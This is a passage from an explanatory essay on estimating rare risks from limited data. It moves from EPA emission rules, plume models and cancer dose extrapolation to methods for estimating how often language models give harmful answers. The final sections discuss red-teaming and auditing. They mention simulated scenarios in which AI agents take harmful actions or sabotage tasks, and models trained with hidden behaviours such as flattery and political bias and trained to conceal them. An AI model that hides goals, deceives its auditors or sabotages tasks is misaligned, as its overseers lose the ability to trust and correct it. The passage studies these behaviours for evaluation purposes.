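10 + 6.96 × 2 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 21

With 30 past runs, t is 2.46, and the limit is

10 + 2.46 × 2 × √(1/30 + 1/3) ≈ 13

The next table shows how the number of samples affects each rule.

| Samples or past runs | Water: multiplier for the highest sample | Air: emission limit |
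|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6 | 21.4 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 13.7 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 13.0 |

Both columns rise as the data become scarcer, which makes the water rule stricter and the air rule looser. A water regulator compares the projection with a fixed standard, so a higher projection makes a permit limit more likely. An air regulator uses the projection as the limit, so a higher projection allows plants to emit more.

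The two methods differ because the water procedure protects the river if the regulator has underestimated the discharge, while the upper prediction limit protects a well-run plant from failing a test by chance. If EPA knows little about how much a well-run plant's emissions vary, it must set a high limit to be confident that the plant will pass. But a high limit allows more pollution, so the missing data leaves the people who breathe the emissions less protected.

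### How the D.C. Circuit treated the formula

The 2013 case concerned emission limits for incinerators that burn sewage sludge. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, objected that the upper prediction limit was not the "average" that the law required. The court thought EPA might be able to justify its use of the prediction limit, but found that the agency had offered little more than one sentence of explanation.

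The court also doubted that the formula worked with small datasets. For sulphur dioxide from one type of incinerator, EPA had 63 test runs from existing units, with results from 0.31 to 40.32 and a mean of 9.38. Results for the best single unit ranged only from 0.31 to 2.26, yet the formula produced a higher limit for that unit than for the whole group. EPA attributed this to the smaller dataset and set the same limit for new incinerators as for existing ones. The formula as given here could not produce a limit above about 8 from three or more results in that range, so EPA presumably used a version for skewed data, which can be even more sensitive to small samples.

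A group of sewage agencies also objected that the formula cannot account for variation missing from the data. They reported that the average lead content of sludge at one set of incinerators rose from 62 milligrams per kilogram in January 2009 to 123 in July. If lead emissions rise with the lead in the sludge, winter tests will underestimate summer emissions, and no formula applied to the winter results can reveal this. EPA replied that pollution controls remove most of the lead, but the only evidence the court could find for this was in a letter written after the rule was final.

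Sentelle wrote that the judges were "hesitant to rubber-stamp EPA's invocation of statistics" without an explanation of why the formulas would give accurate results. The court sent this part of the rule back to EPA but left the limits in force.

In 2014 EPA filed a memorandum, in a case about industrial boilers and waste incinerators, explaining its use of the formula. The court upheld the use of the upper prediction limit in 2016, according to the law firm Quarles, but ruled against EPA on the choice of data. It rejected the limits that would have been different if EPA had considered every boiler in the relevant group, according to Justia's summary of the decision, *U.S. Sugar Corp. v. EPA* (2016).

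Whether the formula holds up in court has continued to depend on how EPA applies it. According to Justia's *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2018), the court ruled against the agency's "ad hoc adjustments" to the calculation in a rule for brick plants. In a later boiler case, the D.C. Circuit (2024) allowed EPA to calculate new limits from its 2013 dataset and leave out more recent data, because the agency wanted the new limits to be consistent with older ones still in force. Consistency is a legal reason to use the old data, but it does not make the data more representative of today's boilers.

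The D.C. Circuit also accepted in 2016 that EPA could leave malfunctions out of the calculation. The law requires limits that reflect the best-controlled plants, which are unlikely to be malfunctioning. The limits still apply during a malfunction, and EPA decides case by case whether to act against the operator. In the worked example, a plant whose filter breaks could emit far more than 13, and the formula can't be used to estimate how much more because it describes only the ordinary variation of a working plant.

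### Calculating a peak of sulphur dioxide

A regulator who knows how a pollutant travels can estimate concentrations where nobody has measured them. Sulphur dioxide, which coal-burning power stations release, can reach harmful levels within minutes or hours, usually near a single large source. In 2010 the EPA set a limit of 75 parts per billion averaged over one hour. An area meets the limit if the level on roughly the fourth-worst day of each year, averaged over three years, does not exceed it.

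In the simplest kind of dispersion model, the wind carries the plume away from the chimney while turbulence spreads it sideways and up and down, with a bell-curve profile in each direction. The concentration at ground level directly downwind is

C = Q/(π u σy σz) × e^(−H²/(2σz²))

Q is the emission rate and u is the wind speed. H is the height of the chimney plus the further height to which the hot gas rises. The sideways spread σy and the vertical spread σz both grow with distance, at rates that depend on the weather. Close to the chimney, the plume is still overhead and the exponential term is almost zero. Far away, the plume has reached the ground but is dilute. If σy is always twice σz, the highest concentration occurs where σz is about 0.7 H, and its value is

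peak ≈ 0.12 × Q/(u H²)

A plant that emits 100 grams a second at an effective height of 100 metres, in a wind of 5 metres a second, produces a peak of about 230 µg/m³, or 89 ppb. Doubling the effective height cuts the peak to a quarter. A 10% error in the height changes the peak by about 20%. Regulators' models also account for hills and buildings, and repeat the calculation at many points for every hour in several years of weather records.

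EPA accepted modelling because sulphur dioxide monitors were few, and many large sources had none where their plumes came down. As with the missed hot spots of fine particles, a low reading at a distant monitor was weak evidence about concentrations there. A model can also estimate the effect of a new plant or a lower emission limit before anyone builds or installs anything.

Industry groups and several states objected that EPA had traditionally judged such areas mainly by monitor readings, and could now use a model to find an area in violation even if no monitor had recorded a violation. They also argued that the models tended to overpredict, particularly if the modeller assumed that a plant always emitted as much as its permit allowed. In the example, a plant that is allowed to emit 100 grams a second but actually emits 40 would produce a peak of about 36 ppb, well within the limit.

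That objection is strong when regulators are deciding whether the air exceeds the limit now, but weaker when they are deciding whether the permit is safe, because the plant could lawfully increase its emissions tomorrow. EPA later let states choose between modelling and placing new monitors near large sources, and it accepted actual emissions in models of existing air quality.

A model also needs a complete list of sources. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a plume model of Delhi using an approximate emissions inventory assembled from online data. The model explained 65% of the short-lived hot spots that their sensors recorded. They had traced some local hot spots to food carts, coal-heated irons and burning incense by walking around with portable monitors. Sources this small and short-lived are hard to include in a city-wide inventory, which may explain some of the remaining 35%.

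### Ethylene oxide in Louisiana

Chemical plants in the industrial corridor between Baton Rouge and New Orleans make and process ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. EPA's Air Toxics Screening Assessment, or AirToxScreen, estimates the gas's concentration in each census tract from reported emissions and a dispersion model. In *Ethylene Oxide in Southeastern Louisiana's Petrochemical Corridor*, Robinson, Tehrani and colleagues (2024) tested those estimates against measurements from a van carrying a laser instrument that took a reading every second.

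The researchers made 23 drives between 31 January and 26 February 2023, on a route that passed as many industrial sites as one eight-hour shift allowed. They planned at least 22 visits to each place, at different times of day, and averaged the readings over squares 500 metres wide. The average across 75 kilometres of the corridor was 31.4 parts per trillion (ppt). About three-quarters of the squares were above 10.9 ppt. Lifetime exposure at that level adds an estimated 100 cancers per million people, the upper end of the risk range EPA considers acceptable. Some plumes were detectable more than ten kilometres from the nearest plant.

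The measured level was higher than the AirToxScreen estimate in all 13 census tracts that Robinson and colleagues compared, by a median of 21.3 ppt. By EPA's estimate of the gas's potency, that difference alone corresponds to about 195 extra cancers per million people. Industry groups dispute the potency estimate, but it does not affect the difference between the measured and modelled concentrations.

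Random error in the instrument is unlikely to explain the gap. The instrument could not reliably detect less than 186 ppt in a single one-second reading, but each square's average combines readings from many visits. Robinson and colleagues put the overall uncertainty at 25%, or about 8 ppt for a level of 31.4 ppt. A constant error would be more serious because averaging doesn't remove it, and it would raise the results for all 13 tracts together. The researchers calibrated the instrument to guard against this. Its readings inside plumes also agreed well with those from a second type of instrument, although that is a better check on high readings than on low ones.

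Part of the gap could arise because the two figures cover different times and places. AirToxScreen's estimates were for 2019, while the measurements came from one winter month in 2023, when emissions and weather may have differed. The van also stayed on roads and its routes targeted industrial sites, so its readings may be higher than the average where the tract's residents live.

The other main possibility is that the model's emission figures were too low. Companies report that about 15% to 36% of the ethylene oxide from petrochemical manufacturing escapes through leaks in pumps, valves and pipes instead of through chimneys. Leaks are harder to measure than chimney gas, and companies cannot report leaks they have not found. The model may also omit gas that was already in the air from distant or unknown sources.

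Comparing the gap at different distances from the plants could help separate these explanations. Unreported leaks should produce a larger gap close to the plants, whereas an instrument error or a missing regional background should produce a similar gap everywhere. Repeating the drives in other seasons would show how much of the gap came from choosing February.

AirToxScreen did better at identifying which pollutants mattered most. *Total cancer risk estimates from measured concentrations of volatile organic compounds* (2025), a later analysis of measurements in the region, found that ethylene oxide contributed between 39.5% and 92.2% of the estimated cancer risk, depending on the tract. Ethylene oxide, chloroprene and formaldehyde together accounted for at least 63% in every tract, and AirToxScreen had identified the same three compounds as the main sources of risk. An agency could therefore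 have used the model to decide what to measure, even though the model probably underestimated ethylene oxide by too much to show that the air was safe.

### When a projection is credible

A projection from few measurements is more credible if it relies on a known mechanism. The plume equation works at an unmonitored site because wind and turbulence act the same way there. The water multiplier has weaker support because it relies on EPA's experience of how much discharges usually vary.

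Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model's chance of giving a harmful answer varies from query to query, and it can vary enormously. If the probabilities were log-normally distributed, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 100, the multiplier for the highest of ten queries would be about 9,600 instead of 3, making the projection too large to be useful for most decisions.

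The mechanism must also have been tested in the conditions where the analyst applies it. The formula for the peak concentration from a chimney gives an infinite result when the release height H is zero, so it cannot describe a leak at ground level. Even a more complete model that performs well for tall chimneys in steady wind needs a separate check for leaking valves on a still night.

Inputs that deliberately overstate the danger make a reassuring result more convincing. If a river would meet the standard even with the highest plausible discharge and very little water, the regulator can be fairly confident that it will meet the standard on ordinary days. An alarming result from the same inputs is much weaker evidence, because those conditions may never occur together. Too many safety margins can also make nearly every discharge look dangerous. EPA dropped several of the margins it had proposed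 in 1985 after five more years of toxicity tests showed how toxic a typical discharge was. In Louisiana, by contrast, the model started from reported emissions, which could easily be too low, so a low estimate was less reassuring.

Finally, someone has to be able to take a measurement that could prove the projection wrong. For ethylene oxide, this was difficult until recently. The badges that factory workers wear cannot detect less than about 20 ppb, more than 1,800 times the 10.9 ppt level. Steel canisters are more sensitive, but ethylene oxide can form inside them during storage. Robinson and colleagues cite a study in which canister results did not correlate with those from a real-time instrument beside them. They knew of no published measurements from the corridor before their own. Until then, the lack of measurements contradicting AirToxScreen was not evidence that its estimates were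 right.

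## Tests that make a rare failure common and then correct for it

A test that gives a few hundred rats the dose people receive is too small to show whether a chemical causes one extra cancer in 100,000 people. Toxicologists therefore give the rats a much larger dose, count the tumours and use that count to calculate the risk at the ordinary dose. Similarly, some researchers now alter a language model so that it fails often, then calculate how often the original would fail.

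### High-dose animal tests

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg explained why experiments at ordinary doses cannot detect very small effects. In mice, about 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 0.15 roentgens would raise the rate by 0.5%. Weinberg calculated that confirming this increase would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence and 195 million at 60%. The experiment needs so many mice because the experimenter has to distinguish the extra mutations from those that occur anyway, and halving the effect roughly quadruples the number required.

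An ordinary cancer test has about 50 animals of each sex at each dose. If none of the 50 develops a tumour, the true tumour rate could still be nearly 6%. In the 1970s, the US National Center for Toxicological Research tried to measure a much smaller effect, using about 24,000 female mice. The study was named ED01, after the dose that produces a 1% effect, and nicknamed "megamouse". One group ate ordinary food, and seven others ate food containing 30 to 150 parts per million of 2-acetylaminofluorene, a known carcinogen.

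Liver tumours increased roughly in proportion to the dose. Bladder tumours hardly increased below about 60 parts per million, then rose steeply. Because the same chemical produced differently shaped curves in the same mice, no single rule works for extrapolating from doses that cause tumours in 1% of animals to doses that cause them in one in 100,000, a rate a thousand times lower.

Suppose a chemical causes tumours in an extra 10% of animals at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and people receive 0.001 milligrams per kilogram. The simplest extrapolation is a straight line from the 10% point down to no extra risk at zero dose. Alternatively, there may be a threshold dose below which the chemical causes no cancer because the body repairs or removes the damage. Even without a threshold, the risk could fall faster than the dose.

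| Assumption | Extra risk at 10 mg | At 1 mg | At 0.001 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the dose | 10% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Proportional to the square of the dose | 10% | 0.1% | 1 in a billion |
| Threshold at 1 mg | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Another test at 1 milligram would probably not show which assumption is right. If tumours never occur naturally, a group of 50 animals has a 61% chance of showing no tumours under the first assumption, 95% under the second and 100% under the third.

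EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) therefore base the choice on how the chemical causes cancer. The assessor first fits a curve to the tumour data and picks a starting point near the low end of the data, often the lower confidence limit on the dose that causes 10% extra risk. If the chemical damages DNA directly, or if people's exposure is already close to the doses that start the process, the assessor draws a straight line from that point to zero. The straight line is also the default when nobody knows how the chemical causes cancer.

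The assessor needs enough evidence to depart from the straight line: it must establish the mechanism and show that the mechanism's effect is not proportional to dose at low doses. The assessor can then divide the starting point by safety factors to set a reference dose, often using ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. EPA uses a straight line for ethylene oxide, which damages DNA, although the starting point comes from cancers in exposed workers.

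Using the straight line by default is a cautious policy. Under the guidelines, the result is an upper bound, and the true risk may be lower or even zero. A figure such as one in 100,000 is therefore not a prediction of how many cancers will occur.

### Importance sampling

Toxicologists have to assume a dose-response curve because they can't calculate from a tumour in a heavily dosed rat how likely that tumour would have been at a low dose. The equivalent calculation is possible for a language model because the model assigns a probability to each successive word, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer.

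Importance sampling makes use of this. The tester draws k answers from an altered distribution Q, in which failures are common, and gives each failure a weight equal to its probability under the original distribution P divided by its probability under Q. The estimated failure rate is

(sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the failing answers x) / k

Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version gives it half the time. Each harmful answer from the altered version then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A thousand answers from the altered version will include about 500 harmful ones, so the estimate of the original model's rate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 10,000. The typical error is about 3% of the true rate. The tester would need about 10 million answers from the original model to get the same precision.

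In practice, the savings are much smaller because a failure can take many forms with different weights. The weights also become less stable as answers get longer. If the two versions' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 100 words, their probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of about 130. A few heavily weighted answers can then determine the estimate.

### Underestimates without a warning

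If Q can produce every failure that P can, importance sampling gives the true failure rate on average over repeated runs. A single run can still be badly wrong, for example when the original model has two failure modes and the alteration makes only the less important one common.

| | Minor mode | Main mode |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the original model | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 |
| Rate in the altered model | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
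| Weight of each failure | 0.00002 | 9 |

The main mode has only a 1% chance of appearing in a run of 1,000 altered answers. The 99% of runs without it give an estimate of about one in 100,000, which is ten times too low. When it appears, a single answer adds 9/1,000 to the estimate, making it about 90 times too high. The average across runs is correct because the rare, large overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

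A typical run misses 90% of the failure rate, but nothing in it would alert the tester. It contains about 500 failures, all with the same weight, so the calculated error is only about 3%. A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it equals the number of failures, which is its highest possible value.

Drawing half the answers from the original model limits overestimates, because no failure can then have a weight above 2. But the main mode would still appear in only about 5% of runs, so the estimates from the other 95% would still be ten times too low.

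### Estimating the rate of harmful answers

Angell and colleagues sampled more than three million answers from each model to estimate its probability of giving a harmful answer to each of 313 harmful requests. They then used importance sampling to estimate the same probabilities from 1,000 answers per request, drawn from an altered version of each model that was more likely to comply. They blended in the original model's word probabilities so that every answer the original could give remained possible. They chose the degree of alteration that best matched the original model's harmful answers on a tenth of the requests.

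Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling across their tests, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 that an answer is harmful. At that rate, direct sampling would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful answer in 500 tries. Most of the importance sampling estimates agreed with those from 10,000 directly sampled answers.

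The direct estimates are a weak check on the smallest probabilities. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 0.05% to 0.18%. At a true rate of one in 10,000, the direct sample has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answers, and Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful answers in the direct sample out of the comparison. Their results are therefore more convincing near one in 1,000 than near one in 10,000. They give some estimates below one in a million, which 10,000 directly sampled answers cannot check.

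The method also helped compare different wordings of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the difference somewhat, but direct sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A precise failure rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another wording of the same request, and a developer needs estimates for many wordings before forecasting the risk from unseen queries.

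They found similar savings when testing for flattery and made-up facts, two faults that can occur in answers to harmless questions. The advantage over direct sampling was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

An error by the automatic judge can distort the estimate more here than in direct sampling. Suppose the original model nearly always refuses a request, and the altered version refuses a tenth of the time. Each refusal then has a weight of about 10. If the judge mistakes one refusal in a batch of 1,000 answers for a harmful answer, it adds 1 percentage point to the estimated failure rate. If the true rate is one in 10,000, that error is a hundred times as large as the rate being measured. Testers should therefore read the highest-weighted failures themselves.

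### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Verifying a rate of one in a billion to within about 10% by direct counting would take around 100 billion answers. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing events whose rates they could calculate another way. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in a short text by one of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2.

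At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including the target. Adding up the target's probability at each step until it first appears, then averaging these totals over many texts, gives the chance that a text contains the target. Every text contributes to the average, even if the target never appears in it. For the rarest events, the standard errors of these reference rates were only about 1%.

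Yang and colleagues trained an altered version of the model for each event and used it for importance sampling. For the 60 GPT-2 events with rates between one in a billion and one in 10 million, they used 128 texts per estimate. On average across these events, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. Such estimates are too rough to compare two similar models but good enough to tell a rate of one in a billion from a rate of one in a million.

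The next table gives the number of texts needed to bring 95% of GPT-2 estimates within a factor of ten. A saving below 1 in the last column means the method needed more texts than direct sampling.

| Event | True rate | Direct sampling | Importance sampling | Saving in computing, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in a 50-word text | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
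| Three words in a set order | 1.2 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common words in a set order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |

Training used 38,400 texts for each single-word event, so it is worthwhile only if the event is very rare. The saving was also smaller when the event could happen in more ways, because the altered model had to make all of them common.

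These estimates are the best verified among the language-model studies discussed here, but the events they measure are easier to work with than real failures. To make a word more common, Yang and colleagues could train the altered model to give that word a higher probability at every step. For a failure in which an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes a database, they suggest training on a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command. If the database could also be lost in another way, this training would not cover it.

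During training, Yang and colleagues used the effective sample size to keep the weights stable. They warn that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". The example with two failure modes has this problem.

Dorman and Gillman instead cut a text at some point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the change by a rule that favours unusual texts. Repeating this many times produces a sample of rare texts, which they reweight to correct for that rule. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events, it estimated the probabilities of the more common ones well but found no examples of those rarer than about one in 100,000. Small edits to a text may never reach a very different text that also counts as a failure.

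### Extrapolating between two versions of a model

Another group of methods works more like a high-dose test. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) combine the next-word scores of a model and a less safe version of it in varying proportions. They measure how often the combination complies with a harmful request at proportions where compliance is common, then extrapolate to the original model. For Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in a roughly straight line as the original model's share increased, wherever the rate was below 50%.

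Pernice and Aranguri tested the extrapolation on requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. The extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers. However, sorting requests into two groups is easier than estimating a rate, and they acknowledge that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere.

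Reichherzer and colleagues checked estimated failure rates against direct counts. They began with Qwen3-8B and its fine-tuned version from the token-comparison example. They reversed fine-tuning's change to the word probabilities and continued past the original model until the failure became common. On their scale, the fine-tuned model is at −1, the original is at 0, and higher settings fail more often. They extended a line through the results at four higher settings to estimate the rates for both models. The estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts and required 87 times fewer answers. They say this result was partly luck.

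They then found a way to estimate the line from a single setting. Suppose two different failing answers have probabilities of 6% and 4% at that setting, for a total failure rate of 10%. If raising the setting by 0.01 makes the first answer 2% more likely and the second 1% more likely, the failure rate rises to

6% × 1.02 + 4% × 1.01 = 10.16%

This is a relative increase of 1.6%, so the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate is 1.6 per unit. The slope is the average response of the failing answers, weighted by how common they are. The tester can calculate this slope from the word probabilities of the failures in one batch, without measuring the failure rate anywhere else.

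If this setting is 4.5, the fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away, and its estimated failure rate is

0.10 × e^(−1.6 × 5.5) ≈ 1.5 in 100,000

A slope of 1.4 would give an estimate three times higher, so a small error in the slope matters over this distance. The estimate will also be wrong if the true curve bends along the way.

The setting also matters. Nearly every answer fails and the curve flattens if it is too high, while a setting that is too low produces too few failures to estimate the slope. Reichherzer and colleagues choose the setting by measuring how far the altered model's answers have drifted from the original's, which requires no grading. They then grade 1,024 answers at that setting.

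They compared 41 estimates with direct counts, 29 for short expressions and 12 for longer functions, where the same security flaw can take several forms. The failure rates went down to a few in 100,000, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. The same batch of answers can also supply an importance-sampling estimate, so the two methods can be compared directly. In the table, 1 is a perfect estimate, and coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared among the altered model's failures.

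| Failure rate by direct count | Coverage | Extrapolation ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 in 100,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 19 in 100,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

The first two rows show both errors from the two-mode example. In the first row, importance sampling missed the failures that mattered and gave an estimate nearly 80 times too low. In the second, one heavily weighted failure made the estimate 11 times too high. When coverage was nearly complete, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation.

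A tester who needs these methods will not know the coverage, because measuring it requires the direct count. A large disagreement between the two estimates is a useful warning, as in the first row, where they differ by a factor of 100. Agreement is less reassuring, because both estimates can be far too low. In the third row they differ by only a factor of three, but one is about eight times too low and the other 24 times too low.

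### Giving promising answers more attempts

Liu and colleagues use only the original model and vary the effort they put into each answer. Their weighted-ensemble method pauses the model partway through a batch of answers, groups the unfinished ones, and makes extra copies of those that look more likely to end in failure.

Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each representing 1% of the probability, and two look dangerous. The tester replaces those two with 50 copies, each representing 0.04%, and draws another 50 answers from the remaining 98 to represent the other 98%. If five of the dangerous copies end in failure and none of the other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. The estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the answers, but good grouping makes it vary less between runs.

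Grouping by a toxicity score worked badly in a test with a small story-writing model, because the first few words of a story rarely show that it will become toxic. Grouping by the model's internal activations at first and switching to the score later worked better. For a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000, two versions of this combined method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping by the score alone needed more than twice as many as direct sampling.

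Averaged over 40 runs, one combination came within 1% of the reference rate, but this overstates its accuracy. The reference rate is uncertain by nearly 30% because it came from about 13 toxic stories in a million. The standard deviation across individual runs was also larger than the rate they were estimating.

The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true failure rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, and reused the existing samples. The weighted-ensemble estimates were off by between 1% and 14%. Estimates from Angell and colleagues' method were 58% too low because its altered model had been built to produce only the original kind of failure. A developer who expects to revise its definition of harm could therefore prefer the weighted ensemble, even if it needs only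 slightly fewer samples.

### Scoring the estimates

Some common scores for comparing these methods favor bad estimates. With relative squared error, an estimate of zero has an error of 1, while an estimate three times the true value has an error of 4 and one ten times the true value has an error of 81. A method that always returned zero could therefore score better than one that was usually about right but occasionally far too high.

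Measuring the error on a logarithmic scale avoids this, but it can reward an analyst for reporting a lower failure rate than they expect. Suppose an analyst thinks that a failure rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in a million. The average is about one in 20,000, and reporting it would get the best expected score under a proper scoring rule. Under squared logarithmic error, the analyst would get the best expected score by reporting one in 100,000, which is five times too low for anyone planning for the expected number of failures.

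*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a proper rule with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. For a true rate q and an estimate p, the penalty is

∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. A higher α penalizes underestimates more heavily. The next table omits ε and adjusts the penalties so that they do not depend on the size of q.

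| α | Penalty for an estimate ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The choice of α can change which method performs best. In tests on very small models, a less biased method generally did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but one that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release has reason to use a high α. A developer deciding which of a hundred possible failures to investigate might use a lower one, because false alarms would use up the time available.

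### Whether the exaggerated failure is the same failure

A large dose can cause cancer by a process that does not occur at a small dose. Sodium saccharin gave rats bladder tumours at very high doses. Later research found that these doses formed deposits in their urine, which damaged the bladder lining and made its cells divide to repair it. People do not react this way, so extrapolating in a straight line from the rat tumours would have predicted human cancers that this mechanism does not cause. The US government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000.

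Something similar may explain the bladder tumours in the megamouse study. Samuel Cohen and Leon Ellwein argued in 1990 that DNA damage rose in proportion to dose in both organs, but high doses also made bladder cells divide faster. High doses can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Vinyl chloride causes cancer after the liver converts it into another substance, and the liver can convert only so much. Beyond that point a higher dose adds few tumours, so a straight line drawn down from a very high dose underestimates the risk at low doses.

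Importance sampling gives little weight to failures that exist only in the altered model. If the altered model often gives an answer that the original would almost never give, the answer's weight is close to zero and it hardly affects the estimate. Toxicologists have no such weight to apply to tumours in rats fed high doses of saccharin. But importance sampling cannot correct for a failure of the original model that the altered model never produced.

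Extrapolation between model versions is closer to the animal test, because it assumes that a trend among exaggerated failures continues down to ordinary ones. Reichherzer and colleagues' extrapolations were close to the direct count in the two tests with no coverage, but about eight times too low in the test with 12% coverage. The trend can evidently continue after the failures have changed, but testers have no good way to predict when it will.

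In both fields, the best check is to reduce the exaggeration and see what changes. A toxicologist can look for early signs, such as DNA damage or faster cell division, at doses too low to cause measurable tumours. A tester can compare failures at several settings intermediate between the altered model and the original. If one kind of failure replaces another as the alteration is reduced, the results from the highest setting are a poor basis for extrapolation.

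### Who can use these methods

Most of these methods require more access than an ordinary user has.

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Direct sampling | The ability to send queries |
| Angell and colleagues | The model's weights and examples of the behaviour |
| Yang and colleagues | The weights, computing power for training, and a training signal related to the failure |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Two related versions of the model and the full next-word probabilities of both |
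| Liu and colleagues | The ability to pause and copy unfinished answers, and internal activations for the best results |

A developer has all of this for its own models, and outside researchers have it for models with public weights. A regulator or customer who can only query a closed model has to use direct sampling, ask the developer for deeper access, or accept the developer's estimate.

Developers also have to go beyond what these studies tested. Yang and colleagues' texts were at most 50 words or word fragments long, and Reichherzer and colleagues used short pieces of code. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that do not reason at length first. An agent that works for hours may produce many thousands of words, and small differences between the original and altered models multiply across them.

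An outsider with ordinary access can still catch a serious underestimate. Suppose a developer claims that a model fails on a certain prompt once in a million tries, and a regulator sends that prompt 300,000 times. If the claim is true, the chance of three or more failures is about 0.4%, so three failures would be strong evidence against it. No failures would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because by the rule of three the true rate could still be ten times higher than claimed.

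## Searching deliberately for the worst case

A tester who wants to know whether a model will ever help someone make a weapon can send it the queries most likely to get that help, learn from the answers and try again. The results of such a search mean something different from those of a representative sample.

### What a search can establish

Developers call a deliberate search for the worst case "red-teaming", particularly when people do it by hand. In automated auditing, one language model invents a situation and plays the user, and the model under test responds. Another model scores the transcripts, and people usually read the most worrying ones.

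If the search finds a real failure, it proves that the failure can happen, but it does not give a failure rate, because the tester chose and adjusted the inputs to produce it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful actions by AI agents in simulated workplaces, then ran their chosen scenarios 20 times with each model. They had often tailored the details to the models they were working with, so they warn that a low frequency in another model may only mean that they had not found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

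Searching for the worst case can help estimate how often a model fails in a particular scenario, but not how often that scenario arises in real use. Suppose a model sabotages its task in 10 of 20 runs of one scenario. If that scenario arises once in a million real tasks, it leads to about one sabotaged task in two million.

Scores averaged over many scenarios have the same limitation. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, its auditing program worked from 250 instructions. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe these instructions as fairly arbitrary in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* and therefore call the absolute scores "not meaningful", although they think clear differences between models generally reflect real differences in behaviour.

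A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a flaw that was there. The chance that it finds an existing flaw is its sensitivity, s. If the prior probability of a flaw is f, and the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a flaw after a clean search:

f(1 − s) / (f(1 − s) + 1 − f)

If 30 of 100 models have a certain flaw, a search with 80% sensitivity finds 24 of them and misses 6. The 70 models without the flaw also pass, so 6 of the 76 models that pass, or 8%, have the flaw. A search with 20% sensitivity misses 24, so 24 of the 94 models that pass, or 26%, have the flaw.

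| Probability of a flaw before the search | After a clean search, 80% sensitivity | After a clean search, 20% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 30% | 8% | 26% |
| 50% | 17% | 44% |

If a developer reports that a search found no failures but doesn't estimate the search's sensitivity, readers can't tell which of the last two columns applies. The amount of effort spent searching is a poor substitute for that estimate, because a large team can spend months looking in the wrong place.

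### Measuring sensitivity with planted flaws

Testers can estimate a search's sensitivity by planting flaws, as they can with a failure detector. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

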